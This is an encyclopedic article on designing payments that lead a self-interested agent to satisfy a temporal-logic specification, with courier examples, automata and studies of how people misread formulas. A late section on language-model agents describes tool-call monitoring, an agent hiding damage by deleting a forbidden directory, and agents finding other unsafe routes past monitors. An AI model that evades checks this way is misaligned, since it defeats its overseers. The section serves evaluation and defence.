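# Incentive design for temporal-logic objectives

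## Paying an agent to meet a specification

Incentive design for temporal-logic objectives is a problem in control theory and computer science. A principal wants an agent's behavior over time to meet a specification, such as "visit the pick-up point, then the customer". The specification is a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order in which things happen. The agent chooses its own actions and has preferences among them, and the principal can only promise money, or something else the agent values, for particular actions. The principal looks for the cheapest promises that lead a self-interested agent to satisfy the formula.

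Principals of this kind appear wherever one party depends on equipment or decisions that belong to another. *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler, 2026) considers the electricity grid, whose operators increasingly rely on independently owned resources and have to pay the owners to take part rather than order them to. The Swiss transmission operator, for instance, pays power plants and local grid companies for reactive power, which helps hold the voltage steady, at a rate that depends on the voltage. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020) describes an online retailer that wants a customer to buy several products over time. The retailer cannot make the purchases itself, but it can offer discounts. The sequence of offers matters because a customer's interest in a video game depends on whether the customer already owns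 the console.

Because real resources are limited, the principal needs to find the smallest total payment that still produces the behaviour it wants. With unlimited money, it could promise a fortune for every desired step, as Savas, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out in *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives*. The smallest sufficient payment is rarely obvious, because a payment that moves the agent now also changes where the agent will be next and what it will want there. Several routes may also lead to the goal at different prices. The principal cannot save money by threatening fines, since in this setting it may add to the agent's rewards but never subtract from them.

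### The agent and its plans

The usual model of an agent that acts repeatedly under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set $S$ of states, a starting state $s_0$, a set $A(s)$ of available actions for each state $s$, and probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the agent's intrinsic reward, which is what the agent gains from taking action $a$ in state $s$ without any payment.

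A made-up courier with three places to be will serve as the example.

| Place | Action | Intrinsic reward | Next place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest area (r) | rest | 3 | rest area |
| Rest area (r) | go | 1 | pick-up point |
| Pick-up point (p) | return | 2 | rest area |
| Pick-up point (p) | deliver | 0 | customer |
| Customer (c) | stay | 0 | customer |

The courier starts at the rest area, and every move succeeds. The principal, say a shop, wants a delivery. Without payments the courier will never make one, because resting earns 3, the largest reward in the table, so resting forever is best however far ahead the courier looks.

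A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. The rule may change from step to step and may involve chance. "Rest at the rest area, return from the pick-up point" is a stationary policy because it stays the same at every step.

An incentive $\gamma_t(s,a)\ge 0$ is a payment that the principal promises at step $t$ and makes only if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The whole sequence of offers is $\Gamma=(\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots)$. When the agent considers action $a$, it adds the payment to its intrinsic reward to get $R(s,a)+\gamma_t(s,a)$, so the model must assume that rewards and payments share one scale. For example, the shop's money must be able to outweigh a reward of 3 for resting.

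How far the agent looks ahead matters as well. In the model that Savas and colleagues set out in 2019, the agent plans $N$ steps at a time, and $N$ is its planning horizon. The principal announces its offers for the next $N$ steps. The agent works out the plan with the highest expected total of reward and payment over those steps and carries it out. Then the two begin again from wherever the agent has arrived, and so on without end. A person who plans her schedule week by week behaves like this, and so does a robot whose limited computing power lets it consider only a few surroundings at once. In planning round $k=0,1,2,\dots$ the agent, starting from state $s$, picks the $N$-step policy $\pi$ that maximises

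$$J_k(\pi,\Gamma)(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(R(S_t,A_t)+\gamma_{kN+t}(S_t,A_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $S_t$ and $A_t$ stand for the state and action at step $t$ of the round, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over chance. An agent with $N=1$ is myopic and takes whatever pays best at once. Savas and colleagues used myopic agents in 2020, mainly to keep the notation light, and called the model restrictive themselves.

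Such an agent takes the current offers as given and does not hold out for better ones. Because offers are never negative, they cannot make the agent worse off within one planning round, but they can over several rounds. Suppose the shop pays a myopic courier just enough to go to the pick-up point and then just enough to deliver. The courier ends up at the customer, where it earns nothing, when resting would have earned it 3 at every step. The payments may not make up for that loss.

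### Four operators for runs

A run is the infinite sequence of states the agent passes through, for example r r p c c c …. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for specifying which runs are acceptable. Its simplest statements are facts about a single state, here "the courier is at r", "at p" or "at c". In a general MDP, labels on the states record which facts hold in each state. The connectives "not" (¬) and "and" (∧) combine these facts, and temporal operators relate them to later points in the run.

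| Operator | Meaning | A run on which it holds | A run on which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next: ○p | The run is at p one step from now | r p c c … | r r p c … |
| Until: r U p | The run reaches p, and is at r at every step before that | r r p c … | r r r r … |
| Eventually: ◇c | The run is at c now or at some later step | r p r p c c … | r p r p r p … |
| Always: □¬c | The run is not at c now or at any later step | r p r p r p … | r p c c … |

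Resting forever violates r U p because "until" requires that p eventually occur. The formulas ◇c and □¬c are negations of each other, so every run satisfies exactly one of them.

Operators can be nested. The formula ◇(p ∧ ◇c) holds if the run is at p at some step and reaches c from there. Savas and colleagues use this pattern for tasks such as "first B, then C". The courier can reach the customer only through the pick-up point, so here the formula is equivalent to ◇c, and the shop's specification is simply ◇c. If a back road led from the rest area to the customer, the two formulas would differ, because a run could satisfy ◇c without visiting p.

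When actions have uncertain outcomes, a policy produces one of many possible runs, each with some probability. For a formula $\varphi$, $\Pr^{\pi}(s_0\models\varphi)$ is the probability that the run from $s_0$ under policy $\pi$ satisfies $\varphi$.

### The problem in full

With these pieces, the problem of the 2019 paper reads as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\Gamma}\quad & \mathbb{E}^{\pi^\star}_{s_0}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t(S_t,A_t)\Big]\\
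\text{subject to}\quad & \pi^\star=(\pi_0^\star,\pi_1^\star,\dots),\\
& \pi_k^\star\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,J_k(\pi,\Gamma)(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and round } k,\\
& \Pr^{\pi^\star}(s_0\models\varphi)=\max_{\pi}\,\Pr^{\pi}(s_0\models\varphi).
\end{aligned}
$$

The principal minimises the expected total payment. The "arg max" condition makes $\pi^\star$ the behaviour that the agent finds best, round after round, given the offers. The probability condition requires this behaviour to satisfy the formula with the highest probability that any policy could achieve, including policies that the agent would never choose unpaid. One optimisation is nested inside another, because the principal has to work out how the agent would respond to a set of offers before judging it.

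The formula need not hold with certainty, because that may be impossible. If one delivery in ten were permanently lost after leaving the pick-up point, no policy could satisfy the formula with probability above 0.9, and the principal would have to secure that probability.

The problem ranks the probability of meeting the specification strictly ahead of money, so it cannot represent a shop that would accept losing one delivery in a thousand to halve its bill. It also sets no limit on total payment, although limited resources were the reason for minimising it. If the cheapest offers cost more than the principal has, the calculation shows only that the principal cannot afford the job.

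In 2019, Savas and colleagues assumed that the principal knows both the agent's reward function and its planning horizon. They defended this with the examples of a manufacturer, which generally wants the highest profit by the end of the fiscal year, and a self-driving car, whose goal is to reach its destination within a certain time. The assumption is plausible for such agents as a first approximation, but knowing an agent's aim does not tell the principal the agent's reward for every state and action. Those rewards determine the cost of control, which is the smallest payment that makes a given action the agent's best choice. In the 2020 paper, a retailer knows a finite list of reward functions, one for each type of customer, but not which type it is facing. An efficient algorithm for the general version of this problem is unlikely to exist.

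### Where the problem came from

The words "principal" and "agent" come from economics, where contract theory deals largely with what the principal cannot see. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, list the main cases: the agent may hide its actions after signing, hide its skills or costs before signing, or send signals about those skills or costs. Contract theory also lets the agent walk away from a bad contract. In the temporal-logic problem, the principal observes every state and action, and the agent cannot walk away, though it may ignore any offer.

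The mathematics owes more to control engineering. In a Stackelberg game, which dates from 1934, a leader commits to a decision and a follower responds. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, studied a variant in which the leader announces first but acts last. Instead of a decision, the leader announces a rule that makes her decision depend on what the follower does. This is the reverse Stackelberg game, and Groot and colleagues illustrate it with a small case. The leader chooses a number $u_L$, the follower a number $u_F$, and each wants a low cost:

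$$J_L=(u_F-5)^2+u_L^2,\qquad J_F=u_L^2+u_F^2-u_Lu_F.$$

The leader prefers $u_L=0$ and $u_F=5$, where her cost is 0. If she commits to $u_L=0$, the follower's best reply is $u_F=0$, and her cost is 25. If she announces the rule $u_L=2u_F-10$, the follower's cost becomes $3u_F^2-30u_F+100$, which is lowest at $u_F=5$. The rule then gives $u_L=0$, so the leader's cost is 0.

It is free because the rule works as a threat. The follower's cost has risen from 0 to 25, but if the follower had stayed at $u_F=0$, the rule would have raised that cost to 100 and the leader's to 125. Ho and colleagues noted that a severe penalty may also hurt the leader, so the follower may not believe the threat. A promised payment, by contrast, costs the principal nothing when the agent turns it down and the full amount when it works, so the design problem has to include the cost of payments. According to Matt and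 colleagues, the control literature of the 1980s generally left out this cost to the leader.

The Delft survey counts *A Control-Theoretic View on Incentives* (Ho, Luh and Olsder, 1982) among the papers that fix the leader's ideal outcome beforehand and then look for a rule that makes it the follower's best reply. Many of the later results concern linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part II* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) lists the reliance on convex, differentiable cost functions among the field's open issues. Such functions can describe a toll that rises with the traffic on a road, but they are a poor fit for an instruction like "first the pick-up point, then the customer", which a run either fulfils or does not.

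Computer scientists studied a version with discrete states and actions, called policy teaching. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers an interested party that can influence an agent's actions only by offering incentives, such as a parent who wants a child to come home after school. The agent's world is an MDP, and the interested party adds non-negative rewards to its states, keeping their expected total within a fixed limit. It tries to induce the policy that is most valuable to itself, which is an NP-hard problem even when it knows the agent's rewards. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) treats the case in which the interested party names the desired policy in advance. If the agent's rewards are known, the incentives can then be found efficiently with a linear program.

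A policy fixes the action in every state, including states where the principal doesn't care what the agent does. A formula such as ◇c requires only that the agent eventually reach the customer, so the principal can choose whichever satisfying behaviour costs least to induce. Savas and colleagues put such a formula into the principal's objective in 2019 and minimised the payments instead of capping them. They say that Zhang and Parkes had left the complexity of this problem open. The footnote in the 2008 paper describes a closely related problem, in which the interested party maximises the value of the agent's behaviour minus the payments, with no cap. That party may decide that a goal is not worth its price, whereas a principal who requires the formula to be satisfied must pay whatever the goal costs. For goals of the form ◇p, where p is any fact about a state, the 2019 paper gives an algorithm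 that runs in time polynomial in the size of the model.

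## Stating an objective as a temporal-logic formula

The shop could easily write its specification as ◇c because only one road leads to the customer. Most instructions need more care. For example, "visit A, then B" may mean that the agent must be at B at some point after being at A, which is written in LTL as ◇(A ∧ ◇B). It may also mean that the agent must visit B but stay away from it until it has been to A, which is written as (¬B U A) ∧ ◇B.

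The run B, A, B satisfies the first formula because it visits A at the second step and B at the third. It violates the second formula because it visits B before its first visit to A. The English sentence has at least two other readings. In the table, x stands for any place other than A and B, and the last place in each run repeats forever.

| Formula | Reading | A B … | B A B … | A x B … | x … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
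| ◇(A ∧ ◇B) | B follows some visit to A | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| (¬B U A) ∧ ◇B | no B before the first A, and B eventually | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| ◇(A ∧ ○B) | B comes directly after some visit to A | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| □(A → ◇B) | B follows every visit to A | holds | holds | holds | holds |

A formula that puts events in order may not require the last one to happen. Without ◇B, the formula (¬B U A) ∧ ◇B would accept a run that goes to A and stays there. The tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives (¬φ₃ U φ₂) ∧ (¬φ₂ U φ₁) as the pattern for three events in order. This pattern keeps the third event from happening before the second, but a designer who also wants the third event to happen has to add ◇φ₃.

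A reward function can also leave the order of visits unspecified. If a designer gives a reward of 10 for the first visit to A and 10 for the first visit to B, visiting A then B earns the same total as visiting B then A.

The choice of reading also affects how much the principal pays. Every run that satisfies (¬B U A) ∧ ◇B also satisfies ◇(A ∧ ◇B), so where the agent can meet both formulas with certainty, the minimum payment for the looser one never exceeds that for the stricter one. But a principal who writes the looser formula and minimises payments will get the cheapest behaviour that satisfies it, which may well be B, A, B.

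### Safety, liveness and co-safety

A safety formula is one for which every violating run has a "bad prefix", a finite beginning after which the run violates the formula however it continues. For example, "never enter the laboratory" is a safety task with the formula □¬lab, and a run has a bad prefix as soon as it enters the laboratory.

As defined in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018), every run that satisfies a co-safe formula has a "good prefix", a finite beginning after which the formula holds whatever comes next. The shop's ◇c is co-safe, and r p c is a good prefix for it. Negating a safety formula gives a co-safe formula, and vice versa.

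A liveness formula is one that can still be satisfied after any finite beginning. An example is □◇kitchen, "inspect the kitchen again and again." No finite beginning settles whether a robot satisfies this formula, because the robot could later start or stop inspecting the kitchen regularly. Some liveness formulas, such as ◇c, are also co-safe.

These differences affect how long the shop must pay. Once the courier has reached the customer, ◇c stays satisfied and the shop can stop paying. If the shop instead wanted □◇p, which requires visiting the pick-up point infinitely often, it would have to pay a myopic courier at least 2 for every trip, because resting earns 3 and going earns 1. The total payment would be infinite, so the problem of minimising it would have no useful answer.

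### The same formula in another environment

A formula refers to labels and their order, but not to the distances or probabilities of any particular environment. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that a designer can therefore reuse a formula in different environments, whereas reward values would need to be retuned.

In their example, an agent should reach a goal $g$ without ever entering a bad state $b$, such as a collision with a table. The agent can choose between two actions. Action $a_1$ leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action $a_2$ leads to the goal without entering a bad state with probability $1-p$, but with probability $p$ the agent enters a bad state and stays there forever. Since $a_1$ never achieves the task, $a_2$ is the right choice for every $p$ below 1.

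Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of $r$ for each step in a bad state, and the agent discounts the future by a factor of 0.8 per step. The actions are then worth

$$V(a_1)=0.64-0.8\,r,\qquad V(a_2)=0.64\,(1-p)-4\,p\,r,$$

where the factor 4 comes from adding up the discounted penalties of an agent that is stuck forever. The agent prefers $a_2$ exactly when

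$$r\,(1-5p)>0.8\,p.$$

Any penalty above 0.16 works when the slip probability is 0.1, but the penalty must exceed 0.48 when the slip probability is 0.15. From 0.2 upwards no penalty works, because raising it lowers the value of the action that risks endless collisions more than the value of the action that guarantees one. The formula ¬b U g needs no such adjustment. Action $a_2$ satisfies it with probability $1-p$ and $a_1$ with probability 0, so it ranks the actions correctly for every $p$ below 1.

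The argument applies to rewards that depend on the current state alone. As Littman and colleagues point out, the obstacle disappears if the agent's state also records whether it has already entered a bad state. Some of the formula's advantage therefore comes from having memory, which a designer can also give to a reward function.

Robot-learning experiments rely on being able to use the same formula in different environments. In *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), a simulated robot has to satisfy formulas such as ¬green U blue, which means "reach a blue region and avoid green ones until then". The regions are placed randomly, so the robot needs a different route in each layout to satisfy the same formula.

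The best action can be hard to identify even when a formula means the same thing in every environment. Littman and colleagues also consider an agent that must stay in a good state forever, □g, and can choose between two actions that keep it there with different probabilities at each step. An action that fails on average once in a million steps satisfies □g with probability 0, as does one that fails every other step. The failure rate must be exactly zero, and no finite number of trials can prove that it is zero rather than one in a billion. A principal who has estimated the probabilities from data may therefore pay for the wrong action. To avoid this, the 2017 paper proposes geometric LTL (GLTL), whose operators expire after a random number of steps.

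The offers don't carry over. If the courier's reward for resting rises from 3 to 5, the shop keeps the objective ◇c but has to pay more.

### What a formula leaves open

Satisfying a formula achieves the intended objective only if the states are labelled appropriately, and temporal logic provides no check on the labels. If the shop's software sets the label "at the customer" whenever the courier's phone is within fifty metres of the door, a courier who drives past satisfies ◇c without handing anything over.

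Even when the labels are correct, the designer has to choose when to read them, as Tumova and colleagues note. For example, the rule □(kitchen → ○room) requires a robot in the kitchen to be in the meeting room at the next step. If the designer records a new step only when the labels change, a two-minute stop in the kitchen is one step and the robot can obey the rule. If the designer reads the labels every second, the same stop breaks the rule because the robot is still in the kitchen at the next step.

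A formula also doesn't measure how bad a violation is. One step on a forbidden floor and a day spent there both violate □¬floor. Signal temporal logic (STL) partly addresses this with a score called robustness. STL is a relative of LTL for continuous quantities such as position or speed, with explicit time limits. For a basic requirement, robustness is the margin by which it holds or fails. For "always", robustness is the smallest margin over time, and for "eventually", it is the largest.

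Suppose a robot should stay within 10 metres of a wireless router, and its distances at three moments are 6, 8 and 12 metres. The margins are 4, 2 and −2, so the robustness of "always in range" is the smallest margin, −2. It would still be −2 if the robot had spent an hour at 12 metres. Robustness here reflects the size of the worst violation but not its duration, and it doesn't specify how much money a metre is worth.

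A formula also doesn't distinguish partial success from complete failure. A courier who collects the parcel and then loses it fails ◇(p ∧ ◇c), and so does one who never sets out, though the shop may care about the difference. The incentive problem from 2019 uses a graded quantity, the probability of satisfaction, but that measures how often the agent succeeds and gives no credit for coming close.

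An agent can also satisfy a formula without doing anything its author wanted. Suppose an office manager wants a caretaker to grant every repair request and writes □(request → ◇grant). The arrow means "if … then", so the part in parentheses is true at any step without a request. If no request ever arrives, the whole run satisfies the formula, which is called vacuous satisfaction. A caretaker who can take the request form offline can satisfy the formula this way.

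Payment makes this more likely. Suppose the caretaker must be paid at least 5 to make a repair but only 1 to take down the form. A manager who minimises payments and whose model includes both actions would offer 1 for taking down the form, so the empty solution can arise without any cheating by the caretaker. Leaving that action out of the model helps only while the manager pays for particular actions. If she pays a bonus whenever the formula holds, the caretaker can still earn it by taking down the form.

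Each obvious repair has a weakness. If ◇request is added, the caretaker can file a request and then grant it, and an honest caretaker fails in any month when nothing breaks. Adding "the form is never offline" closes only one loophole. The safest remedy is to have requests come from people the caretaker cannot influence, which depends on how the office is run rather than on the formula.

### How well people read and write formulas

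A principal has to choose a formula and check that it expresses the intention. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies this skill. The work began after a research talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL and the audience missed it. Such mistakes also appear in published work. The tutorial by Tumova and colleagues includes ¬□epoxy in the task for a robot that should avoid an epoxy floor. This formula only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at least once. Avoiding the epoxy altogether requires □¬epoxy.

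Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers to translate short LTL formulas into English and short English statements into LTL. The statements were about simple devices, such as a panel with three coloured lights. In the follow-up *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested further groups, including attendees of a research symposium on LTL over finite runs. The groups answered different sets of questions, so only large differences between the rows mean much.

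| Group | Formula to English: wrong answers | English to formula: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in a logic course, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 31 students who had only read a textbook, 2022 | 48% | 66% |
| 24 people reached through the symposium, 2023 | 20% | 34% |

Every group did worse at writing formulas than at reading them. The most common error in the 2022 study was leaving out an "always", such as writing □(x → y) when y should hold forever once x has occurred. Many participants also thought that x U y could hold even if y never happens. Nine of the eleven students interviewed in 2022 made this mistake when translating formulas into English. A shop owner with the same misunderstanding might write r U p to mean "rest unless you decide to go", and then pay for a trip she never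 wanted.

A principal also needs to know whether every run that satisfies the formula is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people a question of this kind, most with little or no training in formal logic. Each participant saw 30 capture-the-flag boards, each with a set of STL constraints on the blue team's moves, and had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan could meet the constraints.

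Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three options would give 33%. Showing the constraints as English text or as a decision tree instead of a formula made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were equally confident whether right or wrong.

The participants usually approved the constraints, correctly when these guaranteed a win and wrongly when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop looking once they have found one winning plan. For a principal, wrongly approving a formula is the worse error, because if the formula admits a bad run that costs less to induce than the good ones, a search for the cheapest payments will find it.

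In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to counter the habit. Each of their 55 participants judged ten specifications, now with only two possible answers. Some had to draw three winning paths before they could approve a specification, or one losing path before they could reject it. Some of this group also had software that checked whether the paths obeyed the constraints.

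Accuracy was 62% without drawing, 66% with drawing and 67% with drawing and checking. The differences were not statistically significant, and guessing would have given 50%. Three winning paths don't rule out a losing one, so the exercise may not have corrected the habit it was meant to.

The game was new to everyone in both experiments, and Siu and colleagues caution against reading their percentages as error rates for working engineers. The results still weaken a common argument for formulas, that people can check them easily. The same team examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made similar claims and found none that had tested them on people other than the authors.

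### Translating and learning formulas

Language models can now draft formulas from plain English, but the drafts need checking. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for agents built on language models. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations had the right meaning. That benchmark used the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes planning problems, so the rate for LTL may differ. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) also says that using language models to write STL requires careful human supervision. The supervisor must then check the formulas, which participants in the capture-the-flag experiments found very hard.

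*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) infers a formula from a user's judgments of example runs, so the user doesn't have to read formulas. The program keeps a list of all formulas, up to a given size, that fit the answers so far. It picks two of them, constructs a run that satisfies only one, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate. For "visit A, then B", the program could ask about the run B, A, B, and the answer would decide between the first two formulas in the table of readings.

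In their example, a robot should deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one point the program's best guess is □(pickup → ◇○deliver), which requires some delivery after every pick-up. The program shows the user the run "pick up, pick up, deliver", which this formula allows. The user rejects the run, and the program moves to the correct formula □(pickup → ○(¬pickup U deliver)). The whole exchange takes 16 labelled runs, or 20 if the user gives no hint in words.

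The program found all 36 target formulas when it compared all remaining candidates. After ten starting runs, it needed an average of 6.2 further answers when any sequence of events could serve as a query, and 2.5 when the queries had to be possible in a given environment. Correct hints reduced the number of queries by up to 16%.

Roy and Huang used a simulated user that labelled every run correctly. The program discards every formula that conflicts with a label, so one wrong label from a real person would permanently remove the intended formula. People may find a single run easier to judge than a formula, but the experiment did not test this.

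### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a file editor or a payment service. Its sequence of calls is a run, so LTL applies to it directly. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses rules about these calls, their results and the files on the computer as formulas. Software records which basic statements hold at each step, and a standard verification program then checks the formulas.

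A temporal-logic objective can catch damage that someone later covers up. In one example, an agent editing a document runs a script with a harmless name. The script creates a forbidden directory, and a later step deletes it. The directory is gone from the final state, so a check of that state alone would pass the run. A rule of the form □¬directory fails as soon as the directory appears.

Fu and colleagues built 200 ordinary tasks and 800 tasks with an attack, and ran them on eight software frameworks for agents. Agents still behaved insecurely even with strong defences. The verdicts follow mechanically from the rules, but they depend on simple tests such as whether a text contains a given word. If a rule tests for the word "secret", the same information under another name goes undetected.

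Using rules to stop an agent as it works is harder than using them to grade it afterwards. A review by Dantas and colleagues reports that monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65% in one study of household agents. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Even so, in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review gives most of its main findings the lowest grade of certainty, since each is based on one or two studies.

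Another kind of vacuous satisfaction arises when a specification contains only prohibitions, because an agent can satisfy it by doing nothing. A principal who pays for obedience therefore has to include the task in the specification, as in □¬unsafe ∧ ◇done, so that only tasks that are both safe and complete count.

### Specifications that cannot be met

Combining requirements in this way can produce a specification that no run satisfies. Greenman and colleagues found in a 2022 study that a common mistake was to write (□red) U ¬red for "red stays on until it goes off". If the light is on at the start, the formula requires it to stay on forever and also to go off.

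Software can look for such contradictions, but the general problem is hard. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that, for LTL over finite runs, deciding whether any run satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete. No known algorithm solves PSPACE-complete problems quickly in every case. For STL, how to check efficiently that a set of requirements is consistent is still an open problem, according to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*.

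A consistent formula can also be impossible to satisfy in a particular environment. Suppose the shop wants a delivery but also wants the courier to avoid the pick-up point, written ◇c ∧ □¬p. This would be easy on a map with a back road, but on the courier's map every policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.

The incentive problem from 2019 does not flag this case. The highest achievable probability is now 0, and the courier reaches it by resting, so the cheapest solution is to offer nothing. The shop could mistake the low cost for a good result, so it needs to check the achievable probability before the price.

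The shop then has to revise the specification, and price is a poor guide to which requirement to drop. Keeping □¬p and dropping the delivery costs nothing, because the courier prefers to rest anyway, but the shop hired the courier to make the delivery. The shop could instead rank the requirements beforehand. Tumova and colleagues mention weighted STL, in which a designer can state how important each part of a formula is.

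Weakening a requirement may preserve more of the original objective than deleting it. The shop could replace "never be at the pick-up point" with "be there at most once", which gives ◇c ∧ □(p → ○□¬p). The run r p c c … satisfies this formula, and the shop would already pay a myopic courier to follow that run if it asked only for ◇c. Adding the weaker requirement to ◇c therefore doesn't increase what the shop pays.

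## Turning the formula into states to be reached

The shop pays for an action in a state, but the state of an MDP does not show how the agent got there. If the courier's map now includes the back road from the rest area to the customer, a shop that wants ◇(p ∧ ◇c) can no longer tell from the courier's location alone whether the courier has satisfied the formula. The standard remedy is to add the missing history to the state. Satisfying the formula then means reaching certain states, and a linear program computes the maximum probability of reaching them.

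### An automaton that records progress

For ◇(p ∧ ◇c), the relevant history is whether the courier has yet to visit p, has visited p but not c since, or has done both in that order. A deterministic finite automaton can store this. It has a finite set $Q$ of states, an initial state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states, and a rule $\delta(q,\ell)$ that gives the next state when the automaton is in state $q$ and reads the label $\ell$. "Deterministic" means that there is always exactly one next state.

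For co-safe formulas, *LTL to Deterministic Emerson-Lei Automata* (2017) builds the automaton directly from the formula by working out what remains to be satisfied after each label. Reading r leaves ◇(p ∧ ◇c). Reading p leaves "◇c or ◇(p ∧ ◇c)", which simplifies to ◇c because every run that satisfies ◇(p ∧ ◇c) also satisfies ◇c. Reading c after that leaves nothing. These three remainders are the states of the automaton.

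| State | What remains | After reading p | After reading c | After reading anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | ◇(p ∧ ◇c) | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ | ◇c | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_1$ |
| $q_2$ (accepting) | nothing | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ |

The table assumes that no place is both the pick-up point and the customer. Here is the automaton on two paths that both end at the customer:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
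|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First path | r | p | r | c | c |
| Automaton state | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ |
| Second path | r | r | c | c | c |
| Automaton state | $q_0$ | $q_0$ | $q_0$ | $q_0$ | $q_0$ |

At step 4 both couriers are at the customer, but only the first has satisfied the formula.

### The product model

The product model is an MDP that tracks the agent's place and the automaton's state together. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$, its actions are those of the original model, and its transition probabilities are

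$$
P^{\times}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)=
\begin{cases}
P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s')),\\
0 & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

where $L(s')$ is the label of $s'$. The courier moves exactly as before, and the automaton reads the label of each place the courier enters. It also reads the starting place, so the product starts in $(s_0,\delta(q_0,L(s_0)))$.

Savas and colleagues use this rule in their 2019 paper. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, instead have the automaton read the label of the place the agent leaves, so it lags by one step. The lag doesn't change the probability of satisfaction, but a shop using their rule would register a delivery one step late.

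A run on the map determines the automaton's state at every step. Each run therefore corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. If the formula is co-safe, the runs that satisfy it are exactly those with a good prefix, and the automaton enters an accepting state once it has read one and stays there. For every policy $\pi$, this gives

$$\Pr^{\pi}(s_0\models\varphi)=\Pr^{\pi}\big(\text{the product run reaches } S\times F\big).$$

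Some automata accept later than they could. The formula ◇(c ∧ (○r ∨ ○¬r)) requires a visit to the customer, after which the courier either is or isn't at the rest area. The second part is always true, but an automaton built mechanically from the formula may wait one more step before accepting. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, study the corresponding delay for safety formulas, where an automaton detects a violation late. They conclude that such an automaton is almost as useful in practice as one that detects every violation at once. A late automaton need not cost the shop more either, because once every continuation satisfies the formula, the courier will reach an accepting state without being paid to do so.

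### The highest attainable probability

Now suppose that both roads to the customer are risky. Delivering straight from the pick-up point ends in a permanent breakdown (b) with probability 0.1, and taking the back road from the rest area does so with probability 0.05. The four places and three automaton states form twelve pairs, of which the courier can reach seven. Savas and colleagues divide the product states into three sets:

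- $B$ contains the accepting states. The courier can reach only one of them, $(c,q_2)$.
- $S_0$ contains the states from which no policy can reach $B$. Here these are $(b,q_0)$, $(b,q_1)$ and $(c,q_0)$. The last belongs to a courier who took the back road without the parcel and can now only stay at the customer.
- $S_r$ contains the rest, here $(r,q_0)$, $(p,q_1)$ and $(r,q_1)$.

A simple graph search finds the sets. It starts from $B$ and repeatedly marks every state that has an action with some chance of leading to a marked state. The states that remain unmarked form $S_0$. The shop could also have used this search to find out that the specification ◇c ∧ □¬p was impossible on the original map, because the starting state would have been in $S_0$.

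Let $x_z$ stand for the highest probability of reaching $B$ from product state $z$. The following linear program finds these numbers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_x\quad & \sum_{z\in S_r}x_z\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_z\ge\sum_{z'}P^{\times}(z,a,z')\,x_{z'} \quad\text{for every } z\in S_r \text{ and action } a,\\
& x_z=1\quad\text{for } z\in B,\\
& x_z=0\quad\text{for } z\in S_0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The inequality requires a state's value to be at least the average value of the states that any one action leads to, because the agent could choose that action. The two equations express the facts that success is certain in $B$ and impossible in $S_0$.

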